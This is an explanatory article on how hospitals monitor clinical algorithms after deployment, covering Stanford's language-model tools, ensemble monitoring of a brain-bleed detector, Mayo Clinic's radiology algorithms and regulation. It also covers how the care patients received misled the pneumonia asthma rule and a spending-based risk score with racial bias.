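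For each algorithm, staff write a plan that names the figures to collect, how often to review them, who has to act when a figure changes, and what that person should do. That person may have to update the algorithm, modify it or switch it off. Keyes and colleagues designed the framework around these actions because there is little point in collecting a figure that nobody will act on.

Switching off a tool that a department likes takes some authority. Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, says in Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026) that top executives sit on the AI committees themselves instead of delegating the work. But Keyes and colleagues report that conflicting priorities and different ideas of success make monitoring hard to build into a large organisation, and that its cost is a problem for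 poorer hospitals.

### A screen for hospice care

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) shows what this involves for seven tools built on language models. Stanford calls them automations because each applies one fixed set of instructions to record after record. One searches inpatients' records for people who may be suitable for hospice care, which focuses on comfort near the end of life.

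During development, the team builds a reference set for each automation, with patients' records, the instructions and the answers clinicians have settled on. Staff rerun the automation on this set whenever the supplier updates or withdraws the underlying model, and use the results to decide whether to switch models. They also periodically re-extract some of the same patients' records and compare them with the originals. A difference means that the data feed has broken or that clinicians have changed how they document something. The software logs every error and delay.

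Once the tool is in use, clinicians mark whether they agree with its output, and their answers go into the reference set. For the hospice screen, 81% of this feedback was positive. Stanford also tracks what happens next, and found that clinicians referred 20% of the confirmed patients to inpatient hospice care. That is about 16 referrals for every 100 flags clinicians respond to.

That gap of 65 patients is not necessarily a failure. Clinicians count a flag as correct if the patient may become suitable later, so some referrals may still come. Some families will have said no, and some doctors may have put off a difficult conversation. Stanford also has no dedicated hospice unit. The two percentages don't show how much each factor contributed, but they suggest that a more accurate model would not increase referrals much. If Stanford wants more referrals, it should look at what happens after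 a patient is flagged.

Neither percentage measures how many suitable patients the screen missed, because the feedback covers only patients it flagged. To find out, someone would have to read a sample of the records it did not flag.

The acceptable figure also depends on the tool. Stanford's screen for infections after surgery deliberately flags many possible cases, and the target is for reviewers to confirm about 10% of them. The same rate would be unacceptable for the hospice screen. One automation, which identifies patients who could move to a less intensive site, has no performance figure because Stanford introduced it before consistently collecting feedback.

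### Language models that answer any question

Stanford's clinicians can also use a chat window called ChatEHR to ask a language model anything about a patient's record. In the first three months after its launch in September 2025, 1,075 trained users held more than 23,000 sessions. Staff can compare a risk score with what happened to the patient, and they can check an automation against known answers because its task is fixed. They can't check the chat window in either of these ways, because it produces no such score and no reference set can anticipate everything users will ask.

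Shah and colleagues therefore first looked at what people used it for. They sorted the queries into 849 groups. The largest, with about 30% of queries, was requests for a summary. Software then split 719 summaries into separate claims and looked for support for each claim in the patient's record. On average, a summary had 2.33 unsupported claims. Of these, 0.73 were hallucinations, which had no basis in the record, and 1.60 were inaccuracies, which contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim. Staff who read through the errors from an earlier pilot found that most involved the order of events, mixed-up numbers, actions attributed to the wrong person, or a mistaken impression of the overall plan of care.

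Users rated the tool more favourably, though only about 5% gave feedback. Two-thirds of that feedback was positive. Ratings like these measure satisfaction better than accuracy. Doctors usually ask for a summary because they haven't read the record, so they are badly placed to notice an error such as the wrong date for an operation.

Hospitals increasingly use a second language model to judge the output of the first. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) addresses a new difficulty this creates. If the average number of unsupported claims drops from 2.3 to 1.5, the summaries may have improved, or an update may have made the judge more lenient. To tell which, staff can have the judge score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. If its scores on those cases change, the judge has changed. But a fixed set gradually stops resembling the hospital's current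 patients, so clinicians need to review fresh cases too. Where the judge can block an output before anyone sees it, they should also review some blocked outputs, since a faulty judge might reject good advice.

The number of tools also makes monitoring harder. A hospital may soon have dozens that rely on the same few language models, each tool with its own monitoring plan. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes tracking shared capabilities instead of individual tasks. For example, a hospital could monitor summarising across every tool that does it, so that a fault in the underlying model would show up in all of them together. This would require a standard way to log how staff use the tools, and the proposal does not specify which capabilities to track or which measures to use.

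### When the right answer comes late or never

All measures of accuracy depend on ground truth, which for many algorithms the hospital gets late or not at all. When software checks brain scans for bleeding inside the skull, a radiologist also reads every scan, but the radiologist's report is not an independent check because the radiologist has usually seen the software's output before writing it. If both miss the same faint bleed, their agreement counts as a success unless the patient comes back.

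An independent second reading avoids this, but it is expensive. Suppose one scan in 20 shows a bleed and a department re-reads 100 random scans a month. It will find about five bleeds. A detector with 90% sensitivity would catch 4.5 of them on average and one with 80% would catch four, so the department would need many months to tell the two apart. Most monitoring of radiology software still consists of small manual reviews like this.

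### Five more models read the scan

Researchers in Stanford's radiology department tried another approach, the Ensemble Monitoring Model, which works like a doctor asking five colleagues for their opinion of the same scan. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes its use with a brain-bleed detector.

The detector first reports whether it finds a bleed. Five other models, which the researchers trained for the same task, then read the scan independently. The software calculates the percentage of the five that agree with the detector and uses it to rate confidence in the detector's answer as increased, similar or decreased. If confidence is high, the radiologist can proceed. At lower levels, the advice is to look more closely or get a second opinion.

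The method's main practical advantage is that it needs only the detector's answer. Most other ways of estimating a model's confidence require access to its training data or internal calculations, which companies that sell these products do not disclose. The five models also differ in design, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes than several copies of one design trained from different random starting points, a common alternative.

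Fang and colleagues tested the method on nearly 3,000 scans. When the detector reported a bleed, low-confidence warnings improved accuracy regardless of how common bleeds were, and the benefit clearly outweighed the false alarms. When it reported no bleed, the warnings helped a little if bleeds were common, but the false alarms often outweighed the benefit if bleeds were rare.

A made-up example shows why. A hospital scans 2,000 patients, 100 of whom have a bleed. Its detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The monitor casts doubt on 60% of the detector's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones.

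| Detector's answer | Right | Wrong | Wrong answers doubted | Right answers doubted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 90 | 95 | 57 | 9 |
| No bleed | 1,805 | 10 | 6 | about 180 |

More than half of the detector's "bleed" answers are wrong, so a warning about one is usually justified. Nearly all its "no bleed" answers are right, so on these even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms, about 30 for each missed bleed it finds. If 400 of the 2,000 patients had a bleed, as might happen in a trauma centre, there would be about six false alarms for each missed bleed found. A hospital might still accept 30 extra checks to find one missed bleed, because missing one can kill the patient. But it should make that choice deliberately and set separate warning levels for "bleed" and "no bleed" answers.

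The method fails when all six models make the same mistake. If the detector and the other five models all miss a bleed, agreement is 100% and the radiologist gets a message reporting increased confidence in a wrong answer. This is worse than no message because, as Fang and colleagues note, doctors rely more on software that displays a confidence level.

The models' errors are correlated because some scans are hard for everyone. If the errors were independent, five models that each missed a particular bleed one time in ten would all miss it only one time in 100,000. Fang and colleagues found that the monitor failed mainly on very faint bleeds and features that closely resemble bleeding, which radiologists also find difficult. So the monitor is least reliable on the scans where a radiologist most needs help. Models trained on similar data may also share the kind of shortcut described earlier,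 even if their designs differ.

Adding models helped up to a point, and four or five worked best. More training data also helped, but the gains began to level off at about a quarter of the full dataset. That is encouraging for smaller hospitals, though they would still need labelled scans to train the five models, and a new set for every condition they monitored. Performance also varied by sex, age and race, probably because the training data contained too few patients from some groups.

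The same agreement score can reveal a problem that develops over time. If the share of scans with low agreement normally stays near 5% but climbs to 15% after the hospital buys a new scanner, staff can tell that something has changed without labelling any scans. However, the change may have affected the five models rather than the detector. And if the new scanner causes the detector and all five models to make the same errors, agreement stays high and the chart doesn't show the problem.

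### Changed inputs and lost accuracy

Other methods that work without ground truth examine the data going into an algorithm. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats monitoring as a series of statistical tests, some for changes in the inputs and others for loss of accuracy. This lets a hospital decide in advance how much evidence will trigger action, instead of debating each fluctuation. The input tests can run every day, but the accuracy tests have to wait for labels, and the paper lists the shortage of labels among its unsolved problems.

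With enough patients, the quick test will detect real changes that barely affect a score's accuracy, so it can't replace the slow test. Suppose the average age of a hospital's patients rises from 60 to 61 between two quarters with 10,000 admissions each. If ages have a standard deviation of 18 years, chance alone would typically move the average by about a quarter of a year, so the quick test would almost certainly detect the change. But a year of age makes little difference to anyone's risk of sepsis, so the sepsis score would be about as accurate as before.

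Testing many inputs also produces false alarms. The first Epic score used 50 inputs. If a hospital tested each one every week and accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test, it would get two or three false alarms a week on average, even if nothing was wrong with the score. Input tests can also miss a fall in accuracy, because the relationship between the inputs and the outcome can change while the inputs themselves look normal.

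A simulation in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) gives some idea of what input alarms find in practice. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, ran old chest X-rays from two NHS trusts through two commercial AI products and monitored the process without ground truth. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform. One part of the platform converted each X-ray into a list of numbers and flagged any that lay far from the average. At the threshold used, it would flag a little under a tenth of X-rays even if nothing had changed.

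Most of the unusual X-rays had image-quality problems that staff could fix. Both products kept reporting most findings at the expected rate, after allowing for patients' age and sex. The alarms were useful to the people taking the X-rays but did not show that the AI had become less accurate. The steady rate of findings does not prove that the AI was accurate either, because it could have been making errors at a steady rate. These results cover only one of the trusts, because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days and the team had not extracted the other trust's data in time.

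The platform also tracked how often people agreed with the AI. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected its output on 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed level at one trust and rose at the other. The software did not change during the study, so the rise probably came from the readers. Luis and colleagues suggest that automation bias grew, but the readers could also have learned when the software was reliable, and without ground truth there is no way to know which.

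### What Mayo Clinic found in 17 algorithms

Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has built 17 algorithms for its own radiology departments, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most outline organs or process images, so their errors tend to be less dangerous than a missed bleed. The first went into use in 2019, but serious monitoring began only in the spring of 2024, according to *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026).

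Software checks every day for crashes and memory problems and emails the technical staff. Every week the team reviews how often each algorithm ran, how often it failed and whether the images have changed. A scanner model new to the system triggers an alert. Once a year, as its steering committee requires, the team reviews each algorithm in more depth and asks users for feedback, to check that the algorithm still meets a clinical need.

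The simplest figure, the number of runs, has been the most useful. It fell to zero for two algorithms, one of which maps nerve fibres in the brain and normally ran about 29 times a week. Staff had changed the label that the scanner attached to a series of images, so the software that forwards images to the algorithm no longer recognised it. Until the team updated the forwarding rules, it ran the algorithm by hand on request.

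The other algorithm outlines the prostate for radiotherapy planning. It stopped receiving images after changes to the hospital's computer systems. This time the team retired the algorithm instead of repairing the connection, because another model that could do the job was already in use elsewhere at Mayo.

Neither algorithm had become less accurate, and retraining would have achieved nothing. *High Time for Pathology AI* advises departments in general to find the cause of a change before retraining. It also recommends setting limits in advance that trigger an investigation or a temporary suspension, and keeping the previous version so that staff can go back to it.

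Counting runs works less well for algorithms that doctors rarely need. Three of Mayo's algorithms ran only three or four times a week. At an average of three, a week with no runs would happen by chance about once every 20 weeks, so one such week would mean little unless it happened again. The count also shows only that the software processed a scan, not that anyone looked at the result.

Mayo has a better measure for four of the algorithms, because radiologists click to accept the output, reject it or send it for correction. One week, clicks jumped for an algorithm that measures body composition because a new user had been clicking on its results by mistake while working with another algorithm's results. A click can send a result to the patient's record, so the team explained the error to the user and improved its training material.

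Mayo gets ground truth with almost no extra work for three algorithms that outline organs or blood vessels. Specialists already correct the outlines as part of their normal work, and the team keeps the corrected versions to compare with the originals. Because the specialists start from the algorithm's outline, they may leave in small errors that they would not have made themselves. Staff also reported repeated crashes in an algorithm that outlines the arteries of the neck and brain. Specialists typically needed 19 minutes per case when the algorithm worked and 44 minutes when it failed and they had to start from scratch.

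Cook and colleagues say little about the accuracy of the other algorithms, which is understandable because it is hard to measure. They recorded mostly technical faults, but this partly reflects what they were able to check.

### Calibration often moves first

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) did measure accuracy over time, for four algorithms in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. None was retrained or given a new threshold during the study. Kopanitsa compared each algorithm's results in pre-release testing with its results in the first six months of use and afterwards, month by month.

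None of the four kept the performance it had shown in testing. Calibration drifted in all of them, often before any detectable change in how well they ranked patients. This is expected, since the AUROC measures only ranking and barely moves if better care lowers every patient's risk. A hospital that checks only the AUROC could therefore miss such a change for a long time.

The decline was more closely linked to problems with the hospital's data than to changes in its patients. Missing inputs and late data gave early warning, while measures based on outcomes lagged because outcomes took time to reach the record. This fits Mayo's experience and suggests that a hospital with little money should start by checking that each algorithm receives complete data on time.

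The study is limited because one author carried it out at one organisation, on four algorithms that the paper does not name. It does not show that missing data caused the decline, since a busy period could lead both to gaps in the record and to sicker patients. Some of the drift in calibration may even be a sign of good care, because predictions also turn out too high when doctors respond to them and prevent the events.

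Not every algorithm's performance declines, either. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites research that found deterioration in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but cautions that this is not the share of medical tools that will fail, because the combinations came from several fields. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, describes an algorithm for diagnosing COVID-19 whose AUROC stayed at about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use, varying between 0.66 and 0.74.

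### How many hospitals monitor, and who has to

Stanford and Mayo are unusual. The same review reports that 58.1% of hospitals in a national US sample monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and 47.4% did not evaluate its accuracy after deployment. The review also states that most of the hospitals that monitored AI had no continuous check for drift, but its wording is weak evidence because it also calls 47.4% a majority.

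A hospital that says in a survey that it monitors its AI may not be doing much. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reports that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, found that most institutions had only improvised arrangements. A senior doctor at a major academic hospital recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the hospital's first rule was to check each model once a year.

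US law puts most of the responsibility on manufacturers, and it mainly applies after something has gone wrong. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. But an algorithm that slowly loses accuracy may never cause an event that anyone connects with it, and 510(k) clearance does not generally require the manufacturer to keep measuring accuracy.

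Since the end of 2022, American law has made faults easier to repair by letting manufacturers agree future changes with the FDA in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes each change, such as retraining on images from new scanners, along with the tests the new version must pass and the risks it might bring. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. Without a plan, a company that discovers drift may have to either go through a slow application or leave the old version on sale.

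The EU's medical device rules place a more continuous duty on manufacturers, who must collect and analyse information about their products for as long as they are in use. Article 72 of the 2024 AI Act adds a similar duty for high-risk AI, and the Act also requires organisations that use such systems to monitor them and report risks to the provider. These rules were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year. In Great Britain, rules in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to follow a written plan for monitoring their devices and to report serious incidents to the regulator.

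These laws leave much of the detail open. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* suggests that a company and a hospital could meet Article 72 together by tracking technical measures such as changed inputs and calibration, clinical ones such as missed diagnoses and how often doctors override the algorithm, and organisational ones such as staff training and use for unapproved purposes. It advises them to specify in the purchase contract who will monitor what, since the company usually doesn't know what happened to the patients and the hospital cannot see inside the product. Fang and colleagues want American policy-makers to consider requiring vendors to support monitoring as a condition of deployment, and suggest that the American College of Radiology could check for it when accrediting imaging departments.

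## Two risk scores misled by the care patients had received

A hospital measures an algorithm's accuracy by comparing its predictions with what happened to the patients. These outcomes depend on the care patients received as well as how ill they were, so a model can predict them correctly and still be badly wrong about who needs care. In one well-known case the outcome was death from pneumonia, and in another it was a year's medical spending.

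### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home, which is much cheaper than hospital and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. Every model appeared to do very well. Among the 30% of patients each one rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died, compared with about 11% of all patients.

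One of the eight was a list of rules that anyone could read, such as "if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen is above 47.5, predict low risk". Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, explain how they tuned it. The project's doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients the rules called low risk. To reach that rate, the researchers treated a missed death as 30 times as bad as a needless admission. The rules then called 35% of the test patients low risk, and 15 of those 1,521 had died.

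On one of the project's datasets, the program also learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). When the researchers asked doctors about this, the doctors thought the pattern was probably real, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals had probably admitted these patients immediately, often straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The explanation is convincing, but it rests on clinical judgement rather than a measurement of how much the extra care helped.

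An invented example shows how the care patients receive can mislead a risk score. Of 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 have asthma, and the hospitals send all of them to intensive care. With intensive care 5% of them die, but 20% would die without it. Of the other patients, 10% die wherever they are treated.

| | Patients | Recorded deaths | Recorded risk | Risk at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 20% |
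| No asthma | 9,000 | 900 | 10% | 10% |

A model trained on these records will rank the asthma patients as the safest. If a hospital follows the model and sends them home, 200 of them die instead of 50. In this example, asthma looks protective as long as more than two-thirds of the asthma patients had intensive care.

Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not expose the error, because 5% of asthma patients there do die. Monitoring would reveal it only through extra deaths, after the hospital had acted on the model.

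Ambrosino and colleagues knew their data had a gap of this kind. The database contained only people admitted to hospital, so any model built on it relies on the assumption that the kinds of patients who rarely die in hospital would do just as well at home. They planned to check that assumption on a second dataset that included people treated at home.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still decided against using the networks on patients. The rules had picked up the asthma pattern, so the networks surely had too, and nobody could read a network to find out what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment and so looked safe to send home. The team knew several ways to correct the asthma problem but had no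 way to look for other problems like it. It chose logistic regression, which had also linked asthma to lower risk, but through a single visible weight that the researchers could change.

### A model that doctors can read and edit

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the same 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model, which is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. It computes a risk score as a sum:

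score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

It then converts the score to a probability:

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

In logistic regression each f is a straight line, but here it can take any shape the data support. Software fits each f using many small decision trees. A doctor can view each f as a graph, with the patient's measurement along the bottom and the points it adds to the score up the side. The software then searches for pairs of measurements that matter in combination, such as age and cancer, and adds the most useful pairs to the model, each shown as a coloured map. The pneumonia model has 46 graphs of single measurements and ten maps of pairs.

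The baseline score is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. A patient with both who is otherwise average has a score of about −0.85 and a 30% risk of death. Because the model simply adds the contribution of each factor, a doctor can see how much of that risk comes from the fever.

The asthma graph again showed lower risk for patients with asthma. The researchers could correct it by setting the graph to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the score. Each graph averages zero across the training patients, so removing one does not raise or lower predictions overall.

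Being readable did not make the additive model with pairs less accurate on these data. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two methods that combine many decision trees and are much harder to interpret. The differences are small, and the readable model might be slightly less accurate than the others on another dataset.

The other graphs showed patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because those patients got earlier or more aggressive care. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) adds heart disease and an obstructed airway to the list. Risk also jumped slightly at ages 67 and 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and changes in insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently,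 although Caruana and colleagues warn that it may be an artefact of the model.

A graph like this helps only if someone notices that it looks wrong. The error in the asthma graph was easy to spot because the graph sloped in the opposite direction from what doctors would expect. Suppose another illness carries a 30% risk of death at home but 12% with the intensive treatment such patients usually get, while everyone else's risk is 10%. The graph would show a slightly raised risk. A doctor who expected a raised risk would probably approve it, even though the model understated the danger of home treatment by more than half. Additive models therefore make it easier to notice an effect in the wrong direction than one of the wrong size.

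### Why deleting the rule does not recover the true risk

After the asthma graph is flattened, asthma no longer lowers a patient's predicted risk, but it doesn't raise it either. In the invented example, 950 of the 10,000 patients died, so an otherwise average patient with asthma now gets a predicted risk of about 9.5%, less than half the 20% risk at home. If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 10%, it will still send this patient home.

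Deleting the asthma variable and retraining the model can be worse, because other variables carry the same information. Wheezing is one of the 46 inputs. Suppose that 80% of the asthma patients wheeze and 10% of the others do, and that wheezing itself has no effect on survival. Then 130 of the 1,700 wheezing patients died (7.6%), compared with 820 of the 8,300 others (9.9%). The retrained model treats wheezing as protective, and the error is now harder to recognise. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a variable can change the graphs of the remaining variables.

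Redrawing the graph by hand avoids this, but someone has to choose the new height. To raise a patient's risk from 10% to 20%, asthma would need to add about 0.8 to the score. The doctors know that the number should be positive, but they can't work out from these records that it should be 0.8, because every asthma patient in the example received intensive care.

The team also considered training the model without any asthma patients. This would at least make clear that the model has no information about them, and a hospital could then admit them by default. Another possible repair was to record every asthma patient as having died. That would keep them in hospital, but the model would greatly exaggerate their risk and might do the same for anyone who wheezes.

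The admission decision requires knowing a patient's risk under a specific treatment, in this case home care. A causal diagram with arrows from asthma to intensive care and from intensive care to survival shows why the recorded risk is misleading. It also shows what data would fix the problem, which is data on asthma patients who did not get intensive care but were otherwise comparable. If there are no such patients, no statistical method can estimate the risk under home care. Caruana noted in his 2017 slides that collecting such data deliberately would be unethical, because it would mean withholding treatment from people doctors believe are in danger.

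Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) got better data for *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, using 2,287 patients from five medical institutions, some treated in hospital and some at home. They also changed the outcome, reasoning that doctors deciding where to treat a patient worry about more than death. Besides death within 30 days, they counted severe complications and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, shock, or respiratory or cardiac arrest.

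The wider outcome may also reduce the asthma problem. In the invented example, intensive care saves 15 of every 100 asthma patients. If all 15 were in respiratory failure when they arrived, they would count as bad outcomes along with the five who died, and the recorded rate would be 20%, the correct rate. Patients whom doctors moved to intensive care before their breathing failed would still look safe. Comparing patients at home with those in hospital would also require caution, since doctors mostly send home less ill patients.

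In his 2022 slides, Caruana describes the unedited model, with the asthma pattern left in, as correct for insurers, who want to know how many customers will die given the care they normally receive. The model becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

### Spending as a stand-in for illness

In the second case, many American hospitals and insurers used a risk score to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited because the programmes are expensive. By industry estimates, organisations apply risk scores of this type to about 200 million Americans a year.

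*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such score at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The score used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs, but not race. It was meant to find people with great health needs, but it predicted their medical spending in the coming year.

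Illness leads to spending only if the patient gets care, as this causal diagram shows:

```
illness  →  care received  →  spending
                  ↑
           access to care
```

Two equally ill people can have very different healthcare costs if one of them can't get time off work to see a doctor. Everyone in the study had insurance, but insurance does not provide transport, childcare or a doctor the patient trusts. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care, which is direct evidence that something other than illness affects how much care people get.

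The researchers checked each part of this path in the hospital's data. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. When the researchers held the specific illnesses constant instead, the difference was $1,144. Black patients also had lower spending on surgery and specialists, and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis.

The score reproduced this difference. Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients were also sicker by clinical measures such as blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function.

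However, Black and White patients with similar scores went on to cost about the same. In the top 5% of scores, the average was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A hospital that checked calibration by comparing predicted with actual spending for each race would have found almost nothing wrong. Making the score more accurate would not have helped, because even a perfect forecast of spending would rank Black patients below equally ill White patients. Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this, because the bias was in the outcome the score predicted.

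### What changed when the researchers predicted illness

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, changing only the outcome. One predicted total spending, another avoidable spending (on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table shows the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

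| Outcome predicted | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total spending nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group. The patients in that group would account for a smaller share of the hospital's total spending, but almost the same share of its avoidable spending. Care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and it increases spending on primary care, so even a hospital concerned only with its budget has little reason to predict total spending instead.

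The study's best-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the proportion of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which cannot be known in advance, so the 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a hospital could expect from changing only the outcome the model predicts.

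Human review corrected very little of the problem. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If it had enrolled the same number from each score band, but at random, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%. The doctors could see information from each patient's record, but not that patients with the same score differed systematically in how ill they were.

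The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own insured patients and confirmed the bias, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version that used the same patients, inputs and training method but predicted a combination of health and spending. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

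### The manufacturer's objections and later tests

On the day the study appeared, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, which sells the product under the name Impact Pro. They told the company to stop using the algorithm or show that it did not discriminate. UnitedHealth replied that the study had confirmed the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. In a statement to Healthcare Finance News, its subsidiary Optum called the study's conclusions misleading because the cost model was only one of many pieces of information that customers were meant to use.

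UnitedHealth was right about the forecast, and Obermeyer and colleagues say the same. The two sides disagree about whether a forecast of spending is a suitable way to choose patients for extra care. Optum's point about other information would be stronger if that information had corrected the bias, but at this hospital it mostly did not.

Another company, Milliman (2020), tested two of its own diagnosis-based Medicare models using a definition of bias from the original study and found no indication of racial bias. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than an outside test would provide. Diagnoses also depend on access to care, since a person with diabetes who never sees a doctor won't be diagnosed. The same problem affects the original study's count of chronic conditions, so the real gap in health may have been larger than the study recorded.

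In testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee, Obermeyer (2024) said the bias affects a whole family of algorithms in both the public and private sectors. Medicare's payment formulas have a related problem because they have to predict spending. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes a different remedy, which keeps spending as the outcome but trains the formula on figures adjusted to allow fairer spending on minority groups. Someone then has to decide what fair spending would be, which can't be determined from past spending.

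### Choosing the outcome before building the model

Both repairs began when people used outside knowledge to recognise that the recorded outcome depended on care as well as illness, rather than with a new statistical method. The pneumonia records fit the idea that asthma protects the lungs just as well as the idea that intensive care protects people with asthma. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) explains that different causal diagrams can produce identical data, so a modeller also needs experiments or expert knowledge to choose between them. For the pneumonia models, people needed to know how hospitals treat asthma, and for the spending score, they needed to know which laboratory results indicate poorly controlled illness and which costs a care-management programme can prevent.

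Even if the spending score were changed to predict illness, it would not estimate the programme's causal effect on each patient. The hospital wants to enrol the people who will benefit most and assumes they are those with the greatest needs, which could be wrong. Extra appointments may make little difference to a patient who is very ill with seven serious conditions, but they might keep someone with two badly controlled conditions out of hospital. To find out who would benefit most, the hospital would have to estimate each patient's outcome with and without the programme.

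Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, want developers to think about such questions first. They recommend starting from the improvement in patients' health that a tool should bring about, then working backwards to the decision it should change, the outcome it should predict and the data it needs. Their main example is software that looks for structural heart disease on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap and common test. Confirming the disease takes an ultrasound scan, so the care patients received has again shaped the data, because developers know the right answer only for patients whose doctors ordered a scan.

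If the hospital runs the software only on patients due for an ultrasound, it may avoid some unnecessary scans, but it will not find people whose disease nobody suspected. If it runs the software on everyone with an ECG, the disease will probably be rarer than among patients sent for ultrasound, which would lower the PPV.

Joshi and colleagues also recommend a silent trial, in which the software runs in the background without affecting care. This would catch the fall in PPV if the hospital scanned a sample of the additional patients, but it would miss the asthma error, because doctors would still send asthma patients to intensive care and those patients would still survive. Off-policy evaluation, which they also recommend, is better suited to finding that error because it uses past records to estimate what would have happened if doctors had followed the model. But it needs past patients whom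 doctors treated as the model recommends, and the database of 14,199 pneumonia patients contained nobody treated at home.

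## A diagnostic program that asks what would have caused the symptoms

People had to notice the misleading patterns in the pneumonia and spending scores before they could correct them. Another approach is to build causes into the program from the start. Richens, Lee and Johri (2020) did this for diagnosis in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, and cited the asthma pattern as one of their reasons. All three worked for Babylon Health, a London company with a symptom-checking app. They argued that existing diagnostic programs look for diseases correlated with a patient's symptoms, whereas doctors look for the disease causing them.

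### A network of risk factors, diseases and symptoms

The disease model is a Bayesian network, a causal diagram with probabilities attached. Its three layers contain hundreds of risk factors, diseases and symptoms, each either present or absent. Arrows run from risk factors, such as smoking, to diseases, and from diseases to symptoms. A team of doctors and epidemiologists set the probabilities, taking the frequency of each disease from epidemiological data and the strength of each arrow from medical sources and doctors' estimates.

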